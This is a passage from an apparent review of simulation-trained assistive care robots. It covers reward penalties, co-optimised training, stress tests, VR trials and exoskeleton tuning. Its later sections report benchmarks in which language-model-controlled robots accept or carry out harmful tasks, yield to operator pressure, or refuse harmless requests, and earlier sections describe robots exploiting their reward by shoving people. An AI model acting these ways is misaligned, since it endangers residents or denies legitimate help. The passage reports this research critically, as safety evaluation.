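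Each simulated person in Assistive Gym has exactly one impairment, and none of them gets tired, feels pain or changes her mind. Even this simple modelling is useful, because policies trained without an impairment can fail often when the person has one. Clegg and colleagues trained a pair of policies with a fully capable person, and it dressed her every time. The same policies still succeeded every time when her arm moved involuntarily, but only 53 per cent of the time when it was weak and 57 per cent when her elbow was stiff. Policies trained on weak arms from the start reached 99 per cent with weak arms. Training on an impairment therefore fixes most of the problem, but developers have to anticipate the impairment and simulate it.

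### What the reward penalises

Assistive Gym adds a preference reward to the task reward. It consists entirely of penalties, each with a weight that the programmers chose.

| What the robot does | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moves its gripper fast | 0.25 |
| Presses on the body away from the target | 0.01 |
| Presses near the target with more than 10 newtons | 0.05 |
| Spills food or water on the person | 1 |
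| Sends food or water into the mouth fast | 1 |
| Lets a garment press on the body | 0.01 |
| Applies high pressure with a large tool | 0.01 |

At each step the simulator multiplies each penalty by its weight, adds up the ones that apply to the task, and subtracts the total from the task reward. A robot loses points for pressing harder than ten newtons, about the weight of a litre of milk, but it can still score higher overall if pressing harder completes the task. Erickson and colleagues also cap the strength of the robot's motors, which is a firmer restriction. But when they trained robots to lift a person's arm back onto the bed, the robots often used the thin edge of the tool and incurred the pressure penalty.

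Clegg and colleagues had a rougher time with force. They began with a reward designed for a simulated character who dresses herself, and the robots learned to shove the person and to stretch the garment against her neck. So they added a penalty based on f, the largest force on her body at that moment:

−½ tanh(k(f − m)) − ½

Here m is the force at the middle of the penalty range and k sets how steeply the penalty grows. The expression falls from about 0 for a light touch to −1 for a hard one and then levels off, so once the force is well above m, pushing harder adds almost no penalty. With this penalty and a fully capable person, the peak force stayed below 50 newtons in only 9 per cent of attempts.

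A heavier penalty from the start did not work either. The robot learned to avoid collisions by holding the gown just out of the person's reach, and never dressed anyone. The approach that worked was to train the policies with the mild penalty first, then continue with one that rises in proportion to the force. The share of attempts with a peak force below 50 newtons, which is five times the threshold in Assistive Gym, rose from 9 to 95 per cent for a fully capable person and from 19 to 95 per cent for one with a stiff elbow. For people with a weak arm, who are the least able to push back, it rose only from 33 to 65 per cent.

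The trained policy also put the sleeve on quickly, in about 1.5 seconds, because the reward favoured early progress. Scaling its movements down to a fifth of their size increased the time to 3.8 seconds and lowered the success rate from 100 to 94 per cent, which seems a worthwhile trade-off.

### How much an active partner helps

Erickson and colleagues ran the comparison people usually cite in favour of co-optimisation. They trained four commercial robots with a simulated person who tried to hold still, then trained them again with one who learned alongside them. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts for whichever robot earned the most reward.

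| Task | Person holds still | Person learns with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching an itch | 54% | 68% |
| Bed bathing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |
| Average | 52.8% | 83.2% |

The reported gain of 30.4 per cent is in percentage points. Bathing and dressing account for about four-fifths of it, while drinking improved by only 7 points. But Baxter's average reward for scratching dropped from 225 to 83 when its partner became active. The team left arm lifting out of the second round because an active person often puts her own arm back on the bed.

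That omission indicates that the simulated person does some of the work in the other five tasks. In the scratching task, for instance, she learns to rotate her arm so that the robot can reach an itch on the underside. This is good evidence that cooperation helps, and real care recipients do often cooperate. It is much weaker evidence that the robot has become better at helping, because the test never pairs the robot with somebody who has not learned when to turn her arm. Researchers later built stress tests for that case.

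### One robot dresses another

Clegg and colleagues also tested a simulation-trained policy on real robots. A PR2, a two-armed research robot, pulled a hospital gown sleeve onto the arm of Meka, a humanoid robot standing in for the patient. The team calibrated the simulated cloth against one manually controlled trial and ran the policy at 40 per cent of its normal speed. With Meka's arm straight, the PR2 succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and the force at its gripper never exceeded 8.35 newtons. A separate policy for an elbow bent at 45 degrees succeeded in all 20 trials, with a maximum gripper force of 3.33 newtons.

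Those forces are gentle, and the test shows that a policy learned entirely in simulation can handle real cloth. But it did not test co-optimisation, which trains two policies so that the person moves to help the robot. The team trained only the PR2's policy for this experiment, and Meka held a fixed pose apart from twitches that imitated involuntary movement.

### One objective for patient, carer and exoskeleton

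Care often involves three parties, and this is where central control has its best case. Gordon, Christou and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive assistive robotics*, consider a carer who helps a weak patient to stand while the patient wears a powered exoskeleton around the hips. They write the whole scene as one optimisation problem. The unknowns describe what everybody does, people included. Constraints encode the physics of the bodies and the requirement that the patient starts seated and ends upright. The objective is to minimise

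w_s E_s + w_b E_b

E_s measures the patient's risk of falling, based on the position and speed of her centre of mass throughout the movement. E_b adds up the forces and torques on the carer's lower back.

The team solved this for five simulated patients of different weights and strengths, with 90 per cent of the strength removed from their backs, hips and knees. Without the exoskeleton, the patients' weakness greatly increased the load on the carer's back. The exoskeleton markedly reduced that load, although it has no physical link to the carer. The optimiser reduces the load because the objective includes it, whereas a controller that considered only the patient could do so only as a side effect.

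The weights determine how much of the patient's stability the optimiser will trade for a lower load on the carer's back. In the baseline, w_s is 1 and w_b is 0.0001. The gap mainly reflects units, because the back-load numbers are far larger. With these weights, the optimiser gives up one unit of stability whenever doing so takes more than 10,000 units off the back load. In another run, the team cut w_s to 0.01, which lowered that threshold to 100 units, and the solution sacrificed stability to spare the carer.

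Gordon and colleagues describe the patient's safety as the primary aim and protecting the carer's back as secondary. A weighted sum cannot express that ranking, because a large enough reduction in the carer's back load will always justify some extra risk to the patient. The framework could express it by making a minimum level of stability a constraint, but the published version does not. A fixed pair of weights also treats patients unequally. Stability varied much more between the simulated patients than back load did, so the same weights could leave one patient steady and another close to falling, while their carers had similar back loads.

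The researchers set the weights for the standing task themselves. For rehabilitation, they would have a physiotherapist set them, for example by weighting fatigue heavily just after a stroke and less as the patient recovers. They suggest different weights for end-of-life care. A professional who knows the patient is a sensible choice, but the patient has no stated role. An employer worried about back injuries has a reason to raise w_b. The exoskeleton would then push at slightly different moments, and the patient could not tell from this that she was now carrying more of the risk.

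All of this was done in simulation, and the simulated people moved as the optimiser planned. The exoskeleton's help also peaked much earlier than in recorded human sit-to-stand movements. Gordon and colleagues think this shows how hard such timing is to set by hand, but it could equally mean that their simulated people do not stand up the way real people do. The team left experiments with real people to future work.

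### A robot that estimates preferences

Qin and colleagues' robot, which starts from the task reward alone, relies on two added modules to learn about the diner.

The *anticipation module* takes the recent joint positions of the robot and the diner and predicts the diner's joint positions over the next few steps. The robot's policy receives this forecast along with its normal observations. The forecast covers one second while the spoon is far away and half a second once it is close, when quick corrections matter more.

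The *utility module* estimates how much she minds each item on a list, such as spills, accidental contact and excessive force. It starts with many candidate sets of weights. After each batch of attempts it treats a candidate as more probable the better those attempts score under it, and draws samples accordingly. It then blends the result with what it believed before:

new estimate = γ × earlier estimate + (1 − γ) × latest estimate

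The team uses the estimated weights to calculate the preference part of the robot's reward. They scale that part by the robot's current success rate, so it has little effect until the robot can do the task. As in Clegg and colleagues' two-stage training, the robot first learns to complete the task and then learns to be gentle.

The estimate is circular because it learns from attempts that the diner and robot produce together. If a clumsy robot keeps pressing hard, a candidate that puts little weight on force will score those attempts better, so the robot's own roughness counts as evidence that the diner does not mind. Her policy counteracts this because it trains on her true preferences, and the estimate should improve as both policies stabilise, as it evidently did in simulation.

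The main comparison uses a feeding task, with results averaged over four sets of preferences. All three robots use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Robot | Person's total reward | High-force penalty | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, co-optimised with the true preferences | 115.99 | −2.10 | 100% |
| PPO, blind to preferences | 109.06 | −4.65 | 98.8% |
| Qin and colleagues' method | 118.66 | −0.32 | 100% |

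Their robot did better than the blind one on every measure. It also slightly beat the robot trained on the true preferences, and its force penalty was less than a sixth as large. In bed bathing, it succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the blind robot.

### What that comparison can support

Surprisingly, a robot that estimates the person's preferences did better than one trained on her actual preferences. The team's breakdown of the results may explain why. Her total reward was already 118.21 with the anticipation module alone, and adding the utility module, which estimates her preferences, raised it only to 118.66. Nearly all of the gain in total reward therefore came from predicting her movements, which a co-optimised robot could also do. Nobody tested a co-optimised robot with anticipation, which would show whether separate objectives have any advantage.

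The main table gives the blind robot a high-force penalty of −4.645, but the breakdown gives −18.581 for what appears to be the same robot, with every other number identical. The larger figure is almost exactly four times the smaller, and there were four sets of preferences, so one is probably a total and the other an average. The choice of baseline changes how much of the reduction in force can be credited to each module. Against −18.581, the anticipation module appears to cut the penalty by three-quarters, to −4.642. Against −4.645, it makes almost no difference, and the whole reduction to −0.32 comes from the utility module. If the second reading is right, the anticipation module raises the overall score and the utility module makes the robot gentler, which would be a more useful finding than the headline result.

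The overall score can also hide rough handling. Raising γ from 0.3 to 0.5 increased the person's total reward from 108 to 114 because the robot spilled less, but it almost tripled the high-force penalty.

The samples look small. Every success rate in the bathing comparison is a multiple of five, which suggests about 20 attempts per robot, or 12 successes against 3. By the same reasoning, the difference between 98.8 and 100 per cent in feeding would be one failed meal in 80. The tables don't show how much results varied between training runs. The bathing comparison also doesn't include a co-optimised robot. Erickson and colleagues' best co-optimised robot reached 81 per cent on their version of the task, but the set-ups differ too much to rank the two.

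The more basic limit is that the robot and its simulated diner are still trained together and tested with each other. Separate rewards do not stop them from settling on a convention that only they share. The estimated preferences also shape the robot's policy through its reward during training, but are not inputs to the policy. A new diner with different tastes would therefore need a new training run, which takes about 12 hours for feeding, and her tastes would have to be on the list. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no human participants. Their results are fair evidence that a robot can recover a simulated person's weights without being told them, but do not show that it can infer the preferences of someone it has not trained with.

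### Partners from outside the training

*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) directly addresses the problem of helping a person the robot has not trained with. Its method, PALM, trains one robot with a population of simulated people. In the main task, each person has an itch somewhere on the right arm, and the robot must infer where from how the person moves.

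PALM compresses the last few steps of interaction into a code of four numbers, z. A second network tries to predict the person's next movement from z. If it succeeds, z must contain whatever distinguishes her from other people, and the robot's policy receives z as an extra input. Training minimises

(predicted movement − actual movement)² + c × (penalty for irregular codes)

The penalty keeps similar people close together in the space of codes, so that a new person's code has a chance of falling near a familiar one. PALM predicts a person's movements, which a robot can observe, so it can keep learning after deployment. Earlier methods predicted rewards, which a deployed robot cannot observe. In the experiments, PALM observed each new person for about two and a half minutes and then made a few small corrections to its networks.

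The team divided the arm into four areas, trained the robot on simulated people with itches in three of them, and tested it on simulated people with itches in the fourth. A score of 1 would mean the robot did as well as one that has the hidden information.

| Population | Familiar people | Unfamiliar people | Unfamiliar, after further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
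| Itches anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Anywhere, with varied activity levels | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

PALM beat the alternatives with unfamiliar people. On the simplest population, a plain network with memory scored 0.79 with familiar people, slightly better than PALM, but only 0.25 with unfamiliar ones. In the last row, which has the most realistic variety, PALM earned only about a third of the achievable reward even with familiar people. The further learning added 0.01 to 0.04, which is within the noise for the simplest population.

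He and colleagues generated the population by co-optimisation, with the simulated person and the robot taking turns to learn. They varied how active the people were by penalising effort. Without a large enough penalty, the simulated people swung their arms about and tended to scratch the itch themselves. The team considers the artificial population the main limitation of the work and warns that PALM has no safe behaviour to fall back on when a person is unlike anyone in training.

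In *Robustifying a Policy in Multi-Agent RL with Diverse Cooperative Behaviors*, Osa and Harada (2024) observe that a jointly trained caregiver policy is often sensitive to changes in the care recipient's policy. They respond by training the caregiver with varied styles of care recipient, chosen adversarially so that the robot practises more with those it handles badly.

However, an adversarial search can go wrong in a cooperative task because the most damaging partner is one who sabotages it, as Lauffer, Shah and Carroll (2025) point out in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. A simulated diner who clamps her mouth shut defeats every robot, so the robot in training learns nothing from her. Their remedy allows only partners whose behaviour would be the best response to some possible teammate. A diner who leans in at the wrong moment for one robot qualifies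 because it would be the right moment for another. They developed this method for cooperative problems in general. In care it may exclude too much, since a confused patient's movements need not be a sensible response to any robot, and a safety engineer would want to include such patients in the test.

Hinckeldey and colleagues ran the largest test of robots with people they had not trained with. For each of five tasks, they co-trained 630 pairs of simulated people and robots, then kept only the people. They trained a new robot with 5 of these people and tested it with the other 625. They deliberately made the test hard by choosing the 5 who cared most about speed. The robot did significantly worse with the unfamiliar people, almost entirely because it failed to meet their preferences.

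But this robot's inputs included seven numbers giving the speeds and forces each person liked and how much that person cared about them. It therefore had perfect access to people's preferences, the lack of which Qin and colleagues regard as the central problem, and it still could not act on preferences it had never practised. The gap shrank considerably when the robot trained with more people or with people chosen at random. For this kind of robot, the variety of people in training may matter as much as any method for inferring their preferences.

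The same study found an example of a private convention. When the team swapped partners among 32 co-trained pairs in the scratching task, the members of at least one pair worked well only with each other.

### A person trained first and then frozen

If joint training produces private conventions, an obvious remedy is to stop training the robot and the simulated person together. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, 2026) does this for two of the heaviest jobs in care. The robot either puts its arms under a seated person's armpits and helps her stand, or lifts her off a chair and carries her to another place. The team includes researchers from both camps, as Shikun Ban worked on Qin and colleagues' study and Zackory Erickson created Assistive Gym.

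The simulated person learns first, while the robot follows a scripted motion, so the two cannot adapt to each other. Her reward has three parts. The first is for realism, scored by a separate network trained to distinguish her movements from motion-capture recordings of six volunteers. The second is for variety. She receives a random code at the start of each attempt and earns more if an observer could guess the code from how she moves. The third is for taking part in the task, for instance by raising her head or gripping the robot's handle. Removing the recordings reduced her realism score from 0.38 to almost zero, and removing the code reduced the variety of her movements to a third.

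The team then froze her policy and collected examples for the robot. A scripted controller with complete data on the person's position repeatedly assisted simulated people of two body sizes and different strengths. The team kept 957 successful attempts at standing and 589 at lifting. Finally, they trained the robot to imitate these examples using only its own joint positions and a three-dimensional camera image of the person, which are the inputs it would have in reality.

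In simulation, the robot completed 95.7 per cent of the stands and 74.0 per cent of the lifts. When it stopped lifting partway, the simulated person failed in all 60 attempts, which indicates that she was not standing up unaided. Robots trained only with very weak people succeeded in 94.0 per cent of stands across all strengths, compared with 90.3 per cent for those trained only with strong people. The difference is modest but consistent with the dressing results, where training with capable people prepared the robot badly for weak ones.

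Freezing the simulated person's policy stops her and the robot from adapting to each other, but the robot is still tested with a familiar partner. The test cases used new random draws of strength, posture and style, but from the same frozen policy that had supplied the training examples. The simulated person is also designed to cooperate, because part of her reward is for joining in. The simulation includes no one who would rather stay in her chair, and the robot gets no reward for following the person's preferences.

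Ban and colleagues first tried the simulation-trained robot on a physical manikin, but the robot's arms did not reliably rise high enough to help anyone stand. They then trained the policy further on five real demonstrations, about six and a half minutes in total. After this training, the robot helped one able-bodied participant stand, moving at reduced speed while an operator held an emergency stop. They call this result preliminary and give no success rate. The robot does not directly control how hard it pushes, which seems the most pressing problem to fix before a frail person tries it.

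Training a robot only on successful attempts is an effective shortcut, but it has a drawback. Tytarenko (2024), in *Reducing Risk for Assistive Reinforcement Learning Policies with Diffusion Models*, took half-trained robots in Assistive Gym, kept their successful attempts and trained a new policy to imitate them. The success rate rose from 33 to 86 per cent for feeding, but only from 2 to 12 per cent for bathing, probably because the few successful bathing attempts were too alike to cover the task.

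Ban and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adding examples for the strengths and body sizes that the filter had left underrepresented, but they could not restore the mishaps. They say that the frozen person was never meant to model recovery from unusual robot behaviour, and the filter discards the attempts where such behaviour led to failure. The robot therefore trains on few examples in which an attempt goes wrong and someone corrects it. In the failed lifts, the robot placed its arms badly at the start, the person could not reach the handle, and the robot did not recover. A real patient might fall in that situation.

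## Stress tests and virtual-reality trials

Stress tests search in simulation for human movements that make a robot fail. In virtual-reality trials, real people take the simulated person's place without a robot touching them. Robots directed by a language model need another kind of test, because they can move perfectly and still carry out an instruction they should have refused.

### Searching for a person who makes the robot fail

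It is easy to make an assistive robot fail if the simulated person can move in any way. She could thrash about until the arm hits her, but the designer could fairly object that nobody behaves like that. RIGID, the stress test that He and colleagues built, therefore varies how unusual her movements can be and records how badly the robot performs at each level.

The task is a simplified version of itch scratching in Assistive Gym. The itch is in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, and only the person knows which.

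1. Co-optimise a simulated person and a robot, then freeze the person's policy.
2. Train a new robot to help that frozen person, using the co-optimised robot as a guide. It succeeds with her nearly 100 per cent of the time.
3. Record 40 attempts by this pair, about ten minutes of movement, as the standard for normal behaviour.
4. Freeze the robot and train a new simulated person who gains points when the robot does badly. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell her movements from the recordings, and she loses points when it can.
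5. Repeat step 4 with different balances between the two aims, 54 times in all.

In step 4 the new person maximises

−R − λD

where R is the robot's reward and D measures how far her movements depart from the recordings. At λ = 0 she only tries to make the robot fail. When λ is very large, she moves much as the original person did. The search adds extra values of λ wherever a small change makes her movements suddenly look more natural.

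A graph plots each of the 54 people by how often the discriminator misclassifies her as the original person (horizontal axis) and how badly the robot did, from 0 to 1 (vertical axis). The frontier, a line through the outermost points, shows the worst result found at each level of naturalness. The area under it gives a single score for the robot, and a smaller area means a more robust robot. A good robot's frontier drops steeply as naturalness increases, because only very odd movements make it fail.

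The standard robot's frontier did not drop steeply. He and colleagues found many failures at naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8, where the person still moved much like the one the robot had almost always helped successfully. The failures in their test included the arm hitting the person's head.

They then compared four ways of training the robot.

| Training | Area under the frontier | Success rate |
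|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| Randomised partners | 0.584 | 0.83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Standard, then retrained on failures that RIGID found | 0.473 | 1.0 |

According to the paper's text, the existing robustness methods improve on standard training, but in its table PALM's area is worse than the baseline's. The gap is small, the search is partly random, and the table has no error margins, so PALM may not actually be worse, but these results give no sign that it is better. PALM did beat its rivals with unfamiliar people in earlier experiments, but those people were not trying to make it fail. Randomised partners did reduce the area, but they also lowered success by 17 percentage points.

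Retraining gave the best result. The team selected the simulated people who had done the most damage while still looking fairly natural, and mixed them into further training at a rate of 15 per cent. The robot became more robust without becoming less successful. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the same kind of search supplied both its extra training and its test. A fresh search still left an area of 0.473 on a graph whose total area is 1, so the retrained robot could still fail in many ways.

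### What "natural" means

He and colleagues also checked the frontier against real people in virtual reality. Eight novices let two of the robots scratch them, and then an expert from the team tried to make the same robots collide with the body. None of them produced a point outside the frontier. RIGID had therefore found worse failures than an expert could produce by hand, which is a good reason to use it. The trials don't prove the team's suggestion that the frontier contains every failure, because the novices wanted the robot to succeed and there was only one expert.

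The expert found one robot easier to break than the other, because stretching out an arm sent it into an unstable spin. That robot also had the larger area. This is encouraging, but it is one person's impression of two robots.

Fifteen other novices helped check the naturalness scores. They watched the original simulated person, then compared a RIGID motion with a volunteer's motion that had a similar score, and saw no large difference in how closely the two resembled her. So the discriminator's scores roughly match what people see. But the raters judged only resemblance to a simulated person, so their answers don't show whether a patient would move that way.

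The method's main weakness for care is that it defines "natural" movement as movement close to that of a simulated person produced by co-optimisation. A woman with a tremor, or with an arm that tightens after a stroke, could score as unnatural while moving as she always does. A developer who looked only at the natural end of the graph would then ignore the patients who most need the robot. He et al. say that recordings of real people could replace the simulated ones. Their test needed only ten minutes of movement, so recording people with the relevant impairments seems worthwhile.

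The discriminator also evaluates each moment separately, so the search mainly finds dangerous positions and may miss dangerous timing, such as when a person pauses for a second and then moves just as the arm does.

### From a failure to a failure rate

A stress test can prove that a failure exists but cannot measure how often it will happen in use. That depends partly on how often people make the movements that trigger it, and the search selects movements for the damage they do, regardless of how common they are.

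Suppose RIGID finds that an arm always hits a person who straightens her elbow during its approach. If the arm approaches her 20 times a day and she straightens her elbow in one approach out of 10,000, it hits her about once in 500 days. If she does it in one approach out of 100, the arm hits her about every five days. The stress test gives the same result in both cases, and only watching people can show how often they straighten their elbows.

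A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure, because a better search might have found one. A clean result therefore only justifies moving on to the next test, while one serious failure is enough reason to send a robot back to its designers.

### Real people in the simulator

Ordinary people can reveal a robot's faults without trying to. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) put them in the patient's place in virtual reality for feeding, drinking, scratching and bed bathing. The robots were trained without co-optimisation, using a simulated person who held one pose throughout each attempt. The study therefore cannot show whether an active training partner helps or harms, but it does test the simulated bodies, which matter just as much to a co-optimised robot.

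Eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24 took part. They sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real hospital bed, wearing a headset and holding two controllers that moved the simulated person's head, waist and arms. Each did 16 trials of 20 seconds, one for every combination of four tasks, two robots and two sets of policies. The robots were the PR2 and Jaco, which is a single arm fixed to the wheelchair or a table.

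The team first trained the *original* policies on simulated people who had one fixed height for each sex and whose waist angle did not vary. Pilot sessions with lab members revealed that this was a mistake. For the *revised* policies, the team varied torso height over a range of 20 cm and tilted the waist by up to 10 degrees in each direction. The table gives success rates.

| Task | PR2, original, simulation | PR2, original, real people | PR2, revised, real people | Jaco, original, simulation | Jaco, original, real people | Jaco, revised, real people |
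|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 77% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 59% | 75% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 35% | 25% | 45% | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing | 13% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 46% | 50% | 55% | 46% | 16% | 37% |

Both robots scored 46 per cent in simulation. With real people, the PR2 averaged 50 per cent and Jaco only 16. Jaco sometimes moved behind the wheelchair when it should have been scratching an arm, and the PR2 backed away from someone it was supposed to wash. The PR2 did better at feeding and drinking with real people than in simulation, probably because people move their heads towards a spoon or cup, whereas the simulated person stayed still.

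The revised policies scored about the same as the original ones in simulation, so a developer with only the simulator would have had no reason to prefer them and could easily have released the worse set. This is the study's most important result. If the simulated bodies are wrong, policies are trained and tested on the same errors, so the scores look fine.

Almost all the improvement with the revised policies came from Jaco's results on the drinking and scratching tasks. Jaco got worse at feeding, and neither robot succeeded at bathing with either set of policies, although success required wiping only 30 per cent of the markers on one arm. The study's description of the revised policies as dramatically better is therefore too generous. The exact figures also deserve some caution, because scores from eight people in pass-or-fail trials should be multiples of 12.5 per cent, which 42 and 45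 per cent are not.

The participants noticed the difference between the original and revised policies. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the original policies 1.2 for successful bathing. Across all tasks, they disagreed that the original policies had helped them and agreed that the revised ones had. They also rated the revised policies higher for comfort and for how safe they would feel with a real robot. Every practice trial used a revised policy, which may have given those policies a small advantage.

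A healthy 20-year-old in a headset can tell that a robot's arm is going the wrong way, but would find it much harder to judge whether a washcloth would press too hard on fragile skin. Erickson and colleagues warn that their policies assume a cooperative person. Virtual reality is a good way to reject a robot cheaply before anyone gets hurt, but if a robot passes, researchers still have to show that its touch is safe.

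### Robots that take instructions from a language model

Some newer care robots use a large language model to turn a spoken request into a series of actions. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a companion robot that follows a resident, talks with them and fetches things. A separate vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, halts the robot if it detects a fall. The developers have not yet evaluated the robot in a real care centre.

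*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reported an early safety test of such models. The researchers tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each chatbot that a language model was controlling a robot that had arms and could see, speak and make phone calls. They then listed tasks and asked for a table rating each one as acceptable or unacceptable, and its difficulty from "feasible and easy" to "conceptually impossible". A second version of the prompt asked only about difficulty. The list included 31 harmful tasks, and the researchers classed four of these as impossible, such as sorting criminals from non-criminals by sight.

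| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible | Ratings of impossible tasks as feasible, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

All four chatbots accepted the harmful task of taking away a person's mobility aid without permission. Someone who relies on a walking frame or wheelchair would then be unable to leave the room. Their responses also depended on wording. Every chatbot rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted a request to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

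The first column is the most useful. A chatbot that calls a harmful task feasible may be right, since a robot with arms can move a wheelchair into a corner. Azeem and colleagues still count that answer as a failure because they want a robot to treat harmful tasks as out of bounds. They ran each prompt once, and no robot carried out the tasks. They consider a system unsafe after one dangerous answer until somebody finds and fixes the cause, and they do not treat a perfect score as proof of safety. This rule suits a small test, which can reveal dangerous answers but cannot reliably measure how often they occur.

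### Seventy-two models in a simulated patient room

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) describes a much larger test designed for care. Each language model controlled a robot in a simulated room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. It could choose from 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. The researchers gave it 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories. One instruction was to ignore an emergency alarm, and another was to give one patient medicine labelled for another. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

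On average, the 72 models did so in 54.4 per cent of cases, ranging from 6.3 per cent for the best model to 98.1 per cent for the worst. The median was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The higher rate for open-weight models is awkward for hospitals, because privacy rules often push them towards models they can run on their own machines.

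Newer and larger models did better, so the overall average, which includes GPT-3.5 Turbo's 93.3 per cent failure rate, is a poor guide to any current model. In Azeem and colleagues' test, ChatGPT also ran on GPT-3.5 but accepted only 8 of the 31 harmful tasks. The instructions differed, so this is not a true retest, but the contrast is weak evidence that a model may rate a harmful act as unacceptable and still carry it out.

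The models generally refused theft and vandalism more readily than delaying an emergency response or tampering with a device. One instruction in the device category is to immediately increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, which a doctor might also say. The robot must therefore identify the speaker and check their authority, and a model that only learns to spot requests that sound harmful will not help with this.

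Nakao and Takemoto also tested two possible remedies. Extra training on medical material made 7 of 14 models safer, which is no better than chance. Reminding the 17 worst models to behave responsibly cut their average failure rate only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. With the reminder, one of them, a small medical model, refused 96.3 per cent of harmless requests, up from 7.0 per cent, so a robot running it would probably refuse to bring a patient water.

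### Refusing in chat, complying at the controls

Three tests from October and November 2026 used newer models. The tasks were set in homes and laboratories rather than care settings, but the hazards included medicines and household chemicals, which are also found in care homes.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models five dangerous tasks, such as pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73 per cent of requests for written instructions, but 19 per cent when they saw camera images and steered a simulated robot's grippers. Six of the models controlled a real two-armed robot in the same way and refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. In simulation, telling the models what the objects were made no real difference. In the real trials of the pouring task, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials and went ahead in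 18 of those 21.

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap using 91 simulated household scenes. Ten of twelve models judged more than 87 per cent of the instructions risky when asked, but only two refused more than 70 per cent of them while controlling the robot. The models did worst on poisoning hazards. They put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten, in 61.1 per cent of attempts, and mentioned the danger in only 7.8 per cent. A care robot could easily make the same mistake by leaving such a bottle near a resident with dementia.

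In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) found that unsafe actions across six models and eleven tasks rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent in simulated robot control. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, with no measurable rise in the three proprietary ones. In contrast, all seven models tested by Sun and colleagues were proprietary, and all refused less often when controlling a robot. The results may differ because Alt's robot used ready-made commands such as "pick" and "pour" and the hazards were different, but neither study tested this.

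Alt's operators also pushed back when a model declined, for example by insisting that everything was fine. When controlling a robot, Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of 220 attempts, but complied under pressure in another 54. A hurried carer might well apply similar pressure by telling a robot that a resident always makes that noise and it should carry on. The two GPT models never complied under pressure, but they left 20 and 28 per cent of the harmless control tasks unfinished, often because they stopped to ask a question.

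Four models appear in both Alt's test and Chang and colleagues'.

| Model | Harm in Chang and colleagues' scenes | Unsafe actions in Alt's simulated robot control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.2% | 10% or less |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 26.0% | 11 to 31% (range across all of Alt's settings) |
| Kimi K3 | 67.4% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.6% | 80% |

The two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, do badly in both tests. GPT-6 Astra looks about four times as dangerous in one test as in the other. Neither figure predicts what it would do in a care home, where most requests are harmless and the dangerous ones will differ from those on either researcher's list.

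A low harm rate can also mean that a robot is incompetent. In Chang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-235B caused harm in only 2.9 per cent of hazardous attempts, mainly because it failed at 93.8 per cent of them. They also fine-tuned π0.5, a model that outputs arm movements directly, on harmless demonstrations so that it could do more of the tasks, and its harm rate rose from 19.0 to 34.6 per cent. Developers therefore need to repeat these tests whenever a robot becomes more capable, even if nobody has taught it anything dangerous.

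## Laboratory studies of robots that adapt to people

Most of the laboratory evidence on machines that adapt to a real person comes from studies of walking. An exoskeleton can run through dozens of settings on its wearer in a few hours, and researchers can measure the effect of each from the wearer's breath. No comparable measurement exists for feeding, dressing or washing, so studies of these tasks tend to be smaller and rely more on what participants say afterwards.

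### Tuning an exoskeleton while someone walks

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues had volunteers walk on a treadmill while an optimiser adjusted a motorised ankle exoskeleton to reduce the energy they used. Engineers call this method human-in-the-loop optimisation. The optimised settings cut energy use by about 24 per cent compared with wearing the device with no torque applied.

*Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* (Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the method that ran in a loop, and tested it on ten healthy adults whose average age was 72.

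1. The optimiser proposes a push for the ankle, described by four numbers: its peak strength, the point in the stride where the peak comes, and how long the push takes to build up and to fade.
2. The person walks with that push for two minutes. Breathing equipment measures their energy use, and the treadmill follows whatever pace they choose.
3. A computer combines speed and energy use into a single cost.
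4. The optimiser uses the costs to propose new pushes, and the loop repeats.

Each person tried 96 pushes, which took more than three hours of walking over several days. The cost was

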